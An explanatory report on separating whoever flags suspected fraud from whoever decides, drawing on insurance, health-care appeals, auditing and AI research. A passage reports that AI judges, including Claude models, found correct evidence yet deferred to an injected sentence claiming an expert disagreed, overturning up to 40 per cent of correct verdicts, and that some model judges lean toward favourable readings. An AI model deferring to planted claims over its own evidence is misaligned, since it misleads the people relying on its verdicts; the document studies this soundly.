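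Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more alike if the models shared a provider or a basic design. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

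Shared training data may explain part of this, but even excellent forecasters with the same information will all be wrong when something unlikely happens. Likewise, if Dana's file contains only the missing satellite signal, even a better second model, or one less like the first, won't know about the tow truck.

Reusing the same model for the second check is also a problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers. A good model's answers may deserve some of that preference, so the study compared each judge's scores with reference judgments of quality.

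In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model sticks to its first answer when it can see it. They asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and then asked again, sometimes with advice. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent when they showed it. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer. Hiding the first answer also has a drawback, because when advice contradicted the hidden answer, the model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the evidence justified.

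More recent work finds similar behaviour when models weigh evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Some models correctly labelled new evidence as weakening a conclusion but still affirmed it in the same reply. One model had almost no bias on one kind of task when it used extended thinking, so the problem may not be permanent. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies an earlier step, in which models choose what evidence to test. Bias at that step can keep contrary evidence out of the file.

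### Passing on the suspicion

The second model may also defer to the first one's conclusion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges the record of another AI's work, such as moving a database, and tools to check whether it had succeeded. Each judge first gave a verdict without any hint. The researchers then repeated the test with one added sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

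The sentence overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. The two Claude models in the study usually found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, but then deferred to the expert. They also changed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated longer, so telling them to look harder may not help.

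Giving weight to an expert's opinion is sometimes reasonable, and a real flag, unlike the sentence in the experiment, usually carries some information. But these judges could inspect the database directly. The result also comes from software tasks in which nobody was accused of anything. If it carries over, an insurer should send its deciding model the readings rather than a note saying that the first model suspects tampering.

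A warning reduced the problem but also prevented some useful corrections. When Brown and colleagues told one judge not to rely on earlier reviews, the share of correct verdicts that the sentence overturned fell from 18 to 5 per cent, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected fell from 30 to 12 per cent.

### Giving each side its own advocate

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason to employ two people with opposite aims instead of one neutral investigator. In a dispute between Dana and her insurer over a crash claim, for example, the insurer pays nothing if the only evidence favours the insurer, and pays in full if the only evidence favours Dana. If there is evidence on both sides, or none at all, the insurer pays half.

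The insurer can't see how hard an investigator works, so it has to pay her according to the result. But a split result looks the same whether she found evidence for both sides or did no work. If she earns a fee for a split, she can collect it without working. If she earns a fee only when one side clearly wins, then once she has found evidence for one side, she will lose the fee if she finds evidence for the other.

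A simplified version of the model shows what this costs. Each search looks for evidence on one side, costs $40 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. An investigator who searches for one side gets a clear win in 40 per cent of cases. Searching for both raises this only to 48 per cent, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search is worth $40 to her only if the fee for a clear win is at least $500, which averages $240 per case.

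If two advocates each earn a fee when their own side wins, and each side wins 24 per cent of the time, a fee of about $167 is enough to make each search worthwhile. Together, the two fees cost an average of $80 per case. If searches succeed at least half the time, no fee for a clear win will persuade the single investigator to do both searches.

Advocates hide whatever hurts their side, so the scheme depends on the opponent finding it. An advocate for Dana would therefore need the same access to the device's log as the insurer has. The WISeR pilot implements only half of the scheme, since nobody earns a fee for showing that a refusal was wrong.

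Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested the idea on language models, using 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments. Such judgments tend to follow the prosecution's account when describing the facts. One model played both the judge and a defence lawyer, who challenged the judge at each stage of the reasoning. With Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, the share of innocent defendants wrongly found guilty fell from 84.5 to 16.7 per cent, while the share of guilty defendants wrongly found not guilty rose from 10.0 to 31.3 per cent.

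The lawyer's role mattered more than having an extra check. On another set of cases, the model wrongly convicted 23 per cent of innocent defendants with the lawyer and 56 per cent with a general critic in its place. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the point at which the judge convicts, so raising the threshold for conviction might achieve part of the benefit more simply.

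The method was also unreliable. Wrongful findings on the Korean cases rose from 37 to 46 per cent with Llama 3.1, another small model, and fell only slightly with GPT-4.1 mini, from 60 to 58 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how today's much stronger models would respond to a defence lawyer.

Models can be biased towards leniency as well as guilt. The model judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which graded software, consistently tended towards the favourable reading. An operator should find out which way its own model is biased before deciding which side needs the advocate.

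### A walled-off unit

In *Glenn*, Justice Breyer suggested separating an insurer's claims staff from its finances. Experiments on people give some support to a different separation, between whoever suspects a person and whoever decides.

In *Prime Suspect* (O'Brien, 2009), people read a mock police file. Those who had to name a suspect partway through became more biased against him than those who waited until the end. They remembered the evidence as more incriminating and preferred lines of inquiry that focused on him. Asking them to list reasons they might be wrong reduced the bias, so an organisation can get some of the benefit of separating the roles without hiring a second person.

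In *Guilty, No Doubt*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) had Swedish judges read descriptions of criminal cases and, in some of them, first decide whether to detain the suspect. The judges were more inclined to find a defendant guilty if they had ordered the detention themselves than if a colleague had. This supports the rule in *Murchison* against one person charging and trying the same defendant. But the cases were written scenarios, and neither experiment measured how often claims staff refuse valid claims.

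Having a side to defend can change how people read evidence, even if they had no part in collecting it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people negotiated over a motorcycle accident claim. Twenty-eight per cent of the pairs failed to settle when participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards.

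Organizational separation can keep an investigator's opinion from reaching a claims examiner and stop the finance department from calling her about a large claim. But she still knows she works for the company, which can set her targets and decide whether to promote her. Uber's reviewers in Kraków were a separate team from the software, yet the Amsterdam court found the review of three drivers largely symbolic.

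The most useful evidence that separating the two systems works would be a comparison of an insurer's decisions before and after the change, with independent staff rechecking a random sample from each period. Without that comparison, a judge applying *Glenn* has to rely on the insurer's organisation chart to assess the separation.

### Keeping driving data out of claims

A legislature can also bar insurers from using data collected for one purpose for another. California is the only state that does not let insurers base prices on driving data, according to Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026). The state's AB 311 would have let drivers choose a policy priced that way, while banning insurers from using the data for anything else.

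The July version of the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) made an exception that let an insurer use the data in handling a claim if the driver provided it or expressly permitted its use. Dana could therefore produce a recording that helped her, and the insurer couldn't use one against her without her agreement. This reverses the usual position, in which only the insurer can search the record. The insurer could still refuse her claim on other grounds, though, and she might worry that refusing permission would look suspicious.

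A second difficulty is that the bill would have required insurers to delete the data after using it to set a price, and within six months at most. As with Amazon's scanner data, early deletion protects privacy but might also destroy a record that would clear someone, such as Dana's voltage log. A rule could avoid this by letting her download a copy first.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, which killed it for the year, according to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026). The likely reason was cost, Capitol Weekly reports. The state's insurance department estimated that it would need 14 more staff and about $3.6 million a year once the programme was running. The department also opposed the bill because it might let insurers avoid responsibility for illegal practices by the outside companies that handle the data.

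Consumer groups also opposed the bill. The Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) called for tests for unfair discrimination and more openness about the algorithms. The bill would have limited what insurers could do with driving data, but it would also have let them start using it to set prices. Because it failed, the new limits don't apply, but insurers have less data on Californians' driving than they would have if it had passed.

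### A decider the insurer cannot choose

A reviewer who works for an outside firm may still not be independent. If Dana's insurer picks that firm and can replace it next year, the firm has a reason to keep the insurer happy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about audits of algorithms. It notes that some people call a consultant a "third party" even though the company under audit hires and pays her, and it recommends looking at who selects the auditor, who pays her, what she can inspect and who publishes her findings.

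The best evidence that these arrangements change decisions comes from pollution auditing. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

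For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people.

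The trial can't show which change did the most, because every plant in the second group got all of them. Random assignment and central pay might achieve little without the rechecks. The auditors' bias also ran in the opposite direction from the one in this report. They were lenient because the plants they audited paid them, whereas a decider paid by an insurer has a reason to be severe, since that saves the insurer money. The mechanism is still relevant. People who judge for a living tend to find what suits whoever chooses and pays them, and they do so less when someone neutral chooses them, pays them and checks their work.

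The type of payment also matters. A public agency picks the WISeR companies but pays them for refusals, so assigning requests to them by lottery would not change their incentive to refuse.

### Cost, delay and lost context

Separation is less expensive than it may look because an outsider needs to rehear only the accusations, not every decision. Dana's insurer had 293 flags among 10,000 drivers. At $40 each, proper reviews would cost $11,720, or $1.17 per driver. An outside decider who charged $200 per case would add $5.86 to each driver's yearly bill, before any savings from fewer mistaken cancellations.

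The calculation is less favourable when a payer disputes huge numbers of small bills. Five minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour costs $10, which may be a large part of the price of a cheap test. The payer could save that $10 by paying doubtful bills below a certain amount and checking a random sample for abuse.

Delay harms whoever has to wait without money or cover. If the insurer cancels Dana's policy and an outsider reviews the cancellation three weeks later, a fairer decision may come too late to help her get to work. If her cover continues until the outsider decides, the insurer carries the risk that she really is a cheat, so it has a reason to send the file promptly.

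Lost context is harder to fix. If the engineers who understand Dana's device give an outside decider their opinion as well as their knowledge, the decider may defer to that opinion, as the AI judges did.

One answer is for the system that watches to give the one that decides the full record without a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes an "examiner" that lists the facts but may not characterise or score them, and an advocate that has to cite entries from the list. Wu separates reading each source from combining the readings, with a similar aim. The people who collected the evidence could still answer the decider's questions, preferably where Dana can see the answers.

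It is unclear whether deciders do better with a complete file than with evidence they request themselves. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, studied AI investigators that request evidence about accidents, vehicle defects and server failures until they either state a cause or leave the case open. Gemini 3.8 Flash stated a cause in 17 of 41 cases in which the official investigation had found no definite cause. When the researchers removed the evidence for the conclusion, it still stated a cause in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent when they removed other items.

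In a smaller test on the 20 largest files, a model that Bi and colleagues trained closed 93 per cent of the solvable cases when it requested its own evidence and 61 per cent when it received the whole file at once. With the whole file, it was more cautious but identified the main cause more often. The test covered only 20 files and one small model, so it can't settle the question for insurers.

Even a complete file contains only what somebody chose to record. If the insurer's device measures speed, braking and location but not battery voltage, Dana's file won't show the flat battery, however the later roles are separated, and the decider will have to ask her about it.

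## Contesting a finding when the other side holds the evidence

A decider can learn about the flat battery from Dana only if she gets a real chance to explain it. She needs notice before her cover ends, a specific accusation, the data behind it, enough time to reply, someone new to judge her reply, and cover that continues until that person decides. Together these make up contestability, the practical ability to challenge a finding. Any of them can be missing from a combined system, often without anyone intending it.

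Dana's insurer cancels first and writes afterwards, so she can't reply before she loses her cover.

The accusation may also be too vague to answer. Dana can't tell from a tampering score of 0.83 what she is accused of doing. If the letter mentions only a breach of the policy terms, she may waste her reply proving that she wasn't speeding.

The wording of a refusal can remove the right to reply. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to process visa applications. Officers have to contact an applicant before refusing her if they doubt her honesty, but not if they only find her evidence insufficient. Chinook offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, and an immigration lawyer argues that when they doubt an applicant's honesty, the refusal now cites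 insufficient evidence instead. Applicants in one case raised this argument too late for the court to rule on it.

Dana also needs the data, but her voltage log is on the insurer's servers, if it still exists. The Canadian immigration department routinely deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day. Too much data can also be unhelpful. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "strategic opacity" for hiding what matters by presenting information in a form people can't use. A million accelerometer readings, for instance, would not help Dana find the hour when her battery died. The paper also describes "unwitting opacity", where nobody thought to keep a record, such as why the company chose a threshold of 0.80.

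Time limits tend to favour whoever holds the records. Michigan's software searched six years of claims, but the people accused had 30 days to appeal. If Dana's cover ends before anyone hears her case, she has to buy a new policy, probably at a higher price, while she argues about the old one. Each week of delay gives her more reason to give up, and the insurer loses nothing by waiting.

### Who has to prove it

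Suppose the insurer has deleted the log and nobody can establish why the device stopped sending data. Dana keeps her policy if the insurer has to prove tampering, but loses it if she has to prove that she didn't tamper. The burden of proof also affects which evidence survives, because an insurer that loses whenever the log is missing has a reason to keep it.

US courts generally expect a policyholder to show that her policy covers the loss, and an insurer to prove fraud or an exclusion. Health care disputes are usually about whether a treatment is medically necessary, which the patient has to show. An insurer therefore has less to prove if it bases a refusal on missing evidence than if it accuses someone of lying. These rules apply only once a dispute reaches a court. An organisation can treat a flag as proof in its own process and wait for the customer to disprove it.

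In Dana's case, the burden of proof shouldn't matter much if the decider knows how good the detector is. The tampering detector described earlier was right about only a third of the drivers it flagged, so without other evidence a flagged driver was probably honest. But to make that argument, Dana would need the detector's error rates and the base rate of tampering. The insurer holds those too, if anyone has measured them.

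### How many people appeal

The fullest figures on appeals come from US health insurance. They cover refusals of every kind, whether or not software played a part.

New federal rules required many insurers to publish their prior authorization results by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. In Medicaid managed care, where private plans cover people on low incomes, they refused 14 per cent and reversed 47 per cent of the refusals appealed. In Affordable Care Act plans sold on the federal marketplace, they refused 18 per cent and reversed 43 per cent of the refusals appealed.

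The rules don't require insurers to publish how many people appealed, so when an insurer reports that it reversed half of its appealed refusals, readers can't tell whether it heard two appeals or 20,000.

Other data fill part of this gap. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, which fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that marketplace insurers refused after treatment, about 85 million of them from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for three kinds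 of care after a hospital stay.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
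| Marketplace plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | about a third | 0.1% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For the three kinds of care after a hospital stay, appeal success rates range from 36 to 95 per cent, but the share of all refusals that insurers reversed varies only from 13 to 17 per cent. The services with more appeals had lower success rates. This would be expected if the people with the strongest cases appeal first, though the services also differ in cost and in how ill the patients are.

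Few people go further than the insurer's own appeal process. In 2024, people with marketplace plans took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, about 4 per cent of the refusals that insurers had upheld. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of people with these plans knew they might have a right to an outside review.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 90. The 90 per cent reversal rate doesn't show how many of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, because nobody has checked the other 9,900. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the total could be anywhere from 90 wrong refusals (0.9 per cent), if all the unchecked ones were right, to 9,990 (99.9 per cent), if they were all wrong.

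The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 puts the share of wrongful refusals between 9 and 98 per cent. More appeals narrow the range only a little, because nearly nine in ten refusals remain unchecked.

A random sample of refusals can give a much better estimate of the error rate than the share reversed on appeal. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had coding experts and doctors examine 250 prior authorization refusals, chosen at random from those that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated from this sample that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. Treating that reversal rate as the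 error rate would have overestimated the problem nearly sixfold.

Appealed refusals differ from other refusals, partly because a patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the case is strong and will help with the paperwork. She may also win by sending a document that was missing the first time, so the refusal may have been right on the evidence then available. An insurer may also reverse a refusal for its own reasons. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's quality rating. KFF points out that if few people appeal, an insurer may prefer to reverse those refusals itself.

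All of these push the reversal rate above the true error rate, but the people who don't appeal may include some of those treated worst. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to 40 per cent of the nursing home residents who requested it in June 2024, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. Frail residents probably find it hard to appeal.

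That review also looked at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, against 11 per cent where insurers decided for themselves. Insurers later reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the refusals, because they concern admission to a nursing facility, and the tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

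### Why rare appeals are a weak deterrent

Suppose that all 10,000 refusals in the example were wrong and that each request was worth $1,000. The insurer would pay $90,000 to the people who win their appeals and keep $9.91 million. If every appeal succeeded, it would pay only $10,000 more. If ten times as many people appealed at the same success rate, it would pay $900,000. Once most appeals succeed, making the process easier to use could therefore deter wrongful refusals much more than making it fairer would.

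How strongly appeals deter wrongful refusals depends on the share they correct, and calculating that share requires an independent estimate of the number of wrongful refusals. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, just under 6 per cent. If 13 per cent of refusals were wrongful, as estimated for 2019, appeals corrected at most 44 per cent of the wrongful ones. In the earlier example, an insurer that lost had to pay the $10,000 claim and a further $5,000. With a 44 per cent chance of losing, a wrongful refusal would cost it $6,600 on average, which is still less than paying the claim.

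Appeals have a much smaller effect on marketplace bills. Even if only 1 per cent of the refusals were wrong, appeals would have corrected about one in nine of those errors. Many of the refusals were probably right, since a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill. KFF also leaves out bills that insurers first refused and then paid on resubmission, so its figures exclude mistakes corrected that way.

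A successful appeal usually corrects only one case. If Dana proves that a flat battery caused the gap in her data, her insurer restores her policy, but an ordinary appeal doesn't require it to look for other customers with flat batteries. Appeals would be a stronger deterrent if one reversal required the insurer to recheck everyone its software had flagged for the same reason.

### Asking a court for the evidence

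People who sue can ask the court to order the other side to hand over evidence. Cen and colleagues examined how this works when the evidence concerns software. They started with cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations and used AI search tools to find more. For 13 cases or groups of cases, they recorded what evidence people requested and received. They also checked each for ten recurring features, such as whether the company argued that a general description of its method was enough, that humans had made the decision, or that disclosure would reveal trade secrets.

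A court wants to know why evidence is necessary before ordering its disclosure, but the person asking for it often can't show this without seeing it. Researchers have called this circular problem the privatization of proof.

In a suit against the insurer State Farm, for example, two Black homeowners allege that its software for routing claims and flagging possible fraud led to longer delays for Black customers. The court first limited disclosure to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it had nearly two dozen tools, but it produced no data on individual claims. It then argued that this record was enough to decide whether the case could proceed as a class action. In June 2025 the court rejected that argument and ordered the next stage of disclosure.

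Splitting the work between companies can add another obstacle. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software screened the applications. Workday said the data on how applicants fared belonged to the employers. The employers referred his lawyers back to Workday, whose servers held the data.

Cen and colleagues report that courts refused access in 21 of 24 criminal cases in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is in a mixed sample. This is the closest they come to an overall rate at which courts ordered access, which they couldn't calculate reliably because their cases aren't a random sample. Source code is also the most sensitive thing to ask for, and a court may refuse it while ordering much else disclosed, as the judge did in the *Lokken* case over nH Predict.

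Courts elsewhere were more willing to give claimants access to the evidence. Disabled people in Idaho sued after a state formula cut their care budgets, and they obtained the formula, its weights and the data behind it. They also asked for the tests of its accuracy, but the state had never done any.

The Michigan plaintiffs had to work harder to get evidence. In *Cahoo*, the court rejected arguments based on trade secrets, privacy and cost, and ordered the agency to produce files about MiDAS. The agency had proposed to print claimants' records screen by screen and scan the pages. Several contractor employees' mailboxes no longer existed, some of them deleted after the duty to preserve evidence began. The case settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared by four people.

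The paper itself treats a reversal rate as an error rate. It presents nH Predict's "90% error rate" as fact, but the figure is an allegation in the *Lokken* complaint and covers only refusals that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

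European law lets people obtain some of this evidence without a lawsuit. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have extended the rights that Uber's drivers relied on in Amsterdam.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail. It argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract.

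This matters most when one company scores people and another acts on the scores. Without the ruling, the first company could deny having decided anything, and the second could say that a person had decided. The ruling may also weaken the limit the Amsterdam court set eight months earlier, when it said the right to an explanation applied only to decisions that were solely automated. If a human reviewer relies heavily on a fraud score, the score may now count as the automated decision. The accused still has to show how heavily the reviewer relied on it, and the evidence is in the company's files.

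The second ruling concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must address the individual case, and may include how different data would have changed the result.

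For Dana, a useful explanation might be that an eleven-hour gap had raised her score from 0.20 to 0.83, and that a record of a battery fault would have brought it below 0.80. She would then know to look for the garage receipt.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) adds rights for people who work through apps, including the self-employed. If an automated system makes or supports a decision about a worker, she can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person at the platform. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end her account, and the platform must give her written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give her a substantiated written reply.

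The words "or supports" cover decisions like the one about the Uber driver who lost his right to an explanation because he had an interview. But written reasons on the day of the suspension still come too late to prevent it, and the platform reviews its own decision. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these duties into national law. A directive binds governments, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

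### Correcting the record in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to dispute data that a consumer reporting agency holds about them. If an insurer raises a driver's price because of an agency's report, it must tell her and name the agency. She can then get a free copy of her file and dispute anything in it. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or can't verify, so it bears the risk of missing evidence.

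The Act has three relevant gaps. It generally doesn't cover data that an insurer collects from its own customers, so it wouldn't help Dana. A driver whose car maker sold her data to a broker may therefore have more protection than one who agreed to a device. The right to see a file also doesn't extend to most risk scores, which could include a driving score. Finally, an agency may verify an entry by asking the company that supplied it, even if that company made the error.

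Even getting the file can be difficult. Cen and colleagues describe how CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, refused to give Carmen Arroyo her disabled son's file, although a court had appointed her his conservator. The company required a notarised power of attorney, which he lacked the legal capacity to sign. Its software had flagged him over a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had already dropped. A district court awarded damages under the Act, but an appeal court reversed the award in 2026.

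Maryland's Senate Bill 351 would require insurers to disclose what data they collect through telematics and to set up a process for contesting its accuracy. Insurers could not use the data to cancel a policy, to refuse to issue or renew one, or to raise prices more than once every six months. In February, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged the state senate to pass the bill, which was before a House committee by the end of March.

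The Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) supported the right to contest data, saying it receives many complaints from drivers who don't understand or agree with price changes based on telematics. It took no position on the ban on cancellations. Some insurers accept only customers who join their telematics programmes, and the regulator thought the ban might leave drivers with fewer products.

A process for contesting the data's accuracy would help a driver whose device recorded the wrong speed. It would do less for someone like Mr O, whose insurer drew the wrong conclusion from accurate data. The insurer would also run the process.

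### Fraudsters, trade secrets and a neutral reviewer

Uber and Ola object that disclosure helps people evade fraud checks. That is a good reason not to publish the rules, but a much weaker reason to keep the facts of Dana's own case from her. Telling a driver about an eleven-hour gap reveals little if she unplugged the device herself, while an honest driver may not know about the gap until she is told.

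Explanations would still leak some information. A gang that collected them from hundreds of refused claims could work out roughly where the threshold was. An insurer can limit the damage by relying on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a garage's own records, and by checking some low-scoring cases at random.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because a competitor could copy a formula that took years to develop. One solution is to show the formula only to a neutral reviewer. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* explains that, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims secrecy has to give the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the person's rights. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already examines telematics scores this way.

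A reviewer with full access can find faults that the accused cannot. In the New Jersey case *State v. Pickett*, the defence pointed to an audit of FST, a DNA analysis program similar to TrueAllele. The audit found that FST left out some of the DNA data without reporting it, an error that earlier validation studies had missed. The court ordered TrueAllele's maker to disclose its code too. The company had offered to let an expert read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, taking notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found these terms too burdensome for a meaningful review.

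But a neutral reviewer can stand in for Dana only to check the weights, code and error rates. Dana herself still has to be told about the gap, because the insurer's files don't mention the tow.

Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges decide what a company should disclose. The judge first asks whether the person could prove her claim with the company's evidence but not without it. The judge then compares the ratio of benefit to company risk for the access she requests with the same ratio for the least access needed to reproduce the basis of her claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high. The company can then offer a substitute that serves the purpose equally well.

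Suppose that giving Dana her own log is the minimum. The log is worth $2,000 to her and puts $100 of the insurer's secrets at risk, a ratio of 20. If source code is worth $10,000 to her but puts $50,000 at risk, its ratio is 0.2 and the request for it fails. But the insurer is the main source for the risk estimates, so it can defeat a request by exaggerating them.

A Texas court avoided weighing secrecy against access. Houston's school district used scores from SAS, which also supplied MiDAS's fraud detection software, to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS would not show its code even to the district. The teachers' expert saw part of the code under a court order but could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on everyone else's. In 2017 the judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed without ordering further disclosure. He wrote that the proper remedy was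 "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

That ruling relied on constitutional duties that private insurers don't have. But Cen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for private disputes, letting a company withhold evidence if it accepts that the court may assume the evidence would have hurt its case. Dana's insurer could then keep its fraud model secret but would risk losing the case against her.

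## Rewarding correct decisions instead of findings of fault

Contesting a finding can restore Dana's policy, but the software will score the next driver with a flat battery the same way. Another remedy is to change the system's objective, meaning what its developers train it to do or what its operator or vendor earns money for.

Suppose the insurer's staff have cancelled 83 of every 100 policies with a data gap like Dana's, but only 30 of those 100 drivers had tampered. The table shows what software would learn to do with her file under each of three objectives.

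| Objective | What counts as success | What happens to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved, or faults found | A cancelled policy | The software cancels, whether or not she tampered |
| Agreement with past decisions | The answer staff gave before | It scores her at 0.83 and cancels |
| Correctness on an independent recheck | The answer a fresh decider reaches | It scores her at 0.30 and leaves her insured |

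Money saved is the easiest objective to measure, because the figures are already in the insurer's accounts. Past decisions provide thousands of training examples, and training the system to agree with them makes it treat similar drivers alike. But a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce every mistake the staff made.

Rechecks are expensive, so an organisation will seldom have enough to train a model from scratch. It can instead train the model on old decisions to rank cases by how suspicious they are, then use the rechecks to convert each score into a probability. If 30 of 100 rechecked drivers with a score of 0.83 had tampered, the software should report 0.30. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* gives some support for separating these steps. In its simulations, a model could rank cases well and still be poor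 at estimating how much fraud it had missed. However, the ranking may also be wrong if staff treated some groups of drivers more harshly than others.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

Suppose a vendor judges 100,000 gaps in driving data a year for several insurers. It finds tampering in 10,000 cases and clears the other 90,000. A body independent of the vendor and the insurers keeps the full list of decisions and randomly samples 400 findings of tampering and 400 cleared cases.

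This body mixes the 800 files together and removes the scores, the letters and anything else that reveals the first result. If reviewers knew that every file had led to a cancellation, they could guess the earlier answer. They also need facts that aren't in the file, such as Dana's tow truck, so somebody has to call her, and she will probably mention that she lost her policy. To keep that from the reviewer, one person could make the calls and write down the facts, and another could decide.

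If the reviewers conclude that 40 of the 400 findings (10 per cent) were wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029), so the vendor has probably made between 700 and 1,300 wrongful findings. Halving the margin would take about four times as many rechecks.

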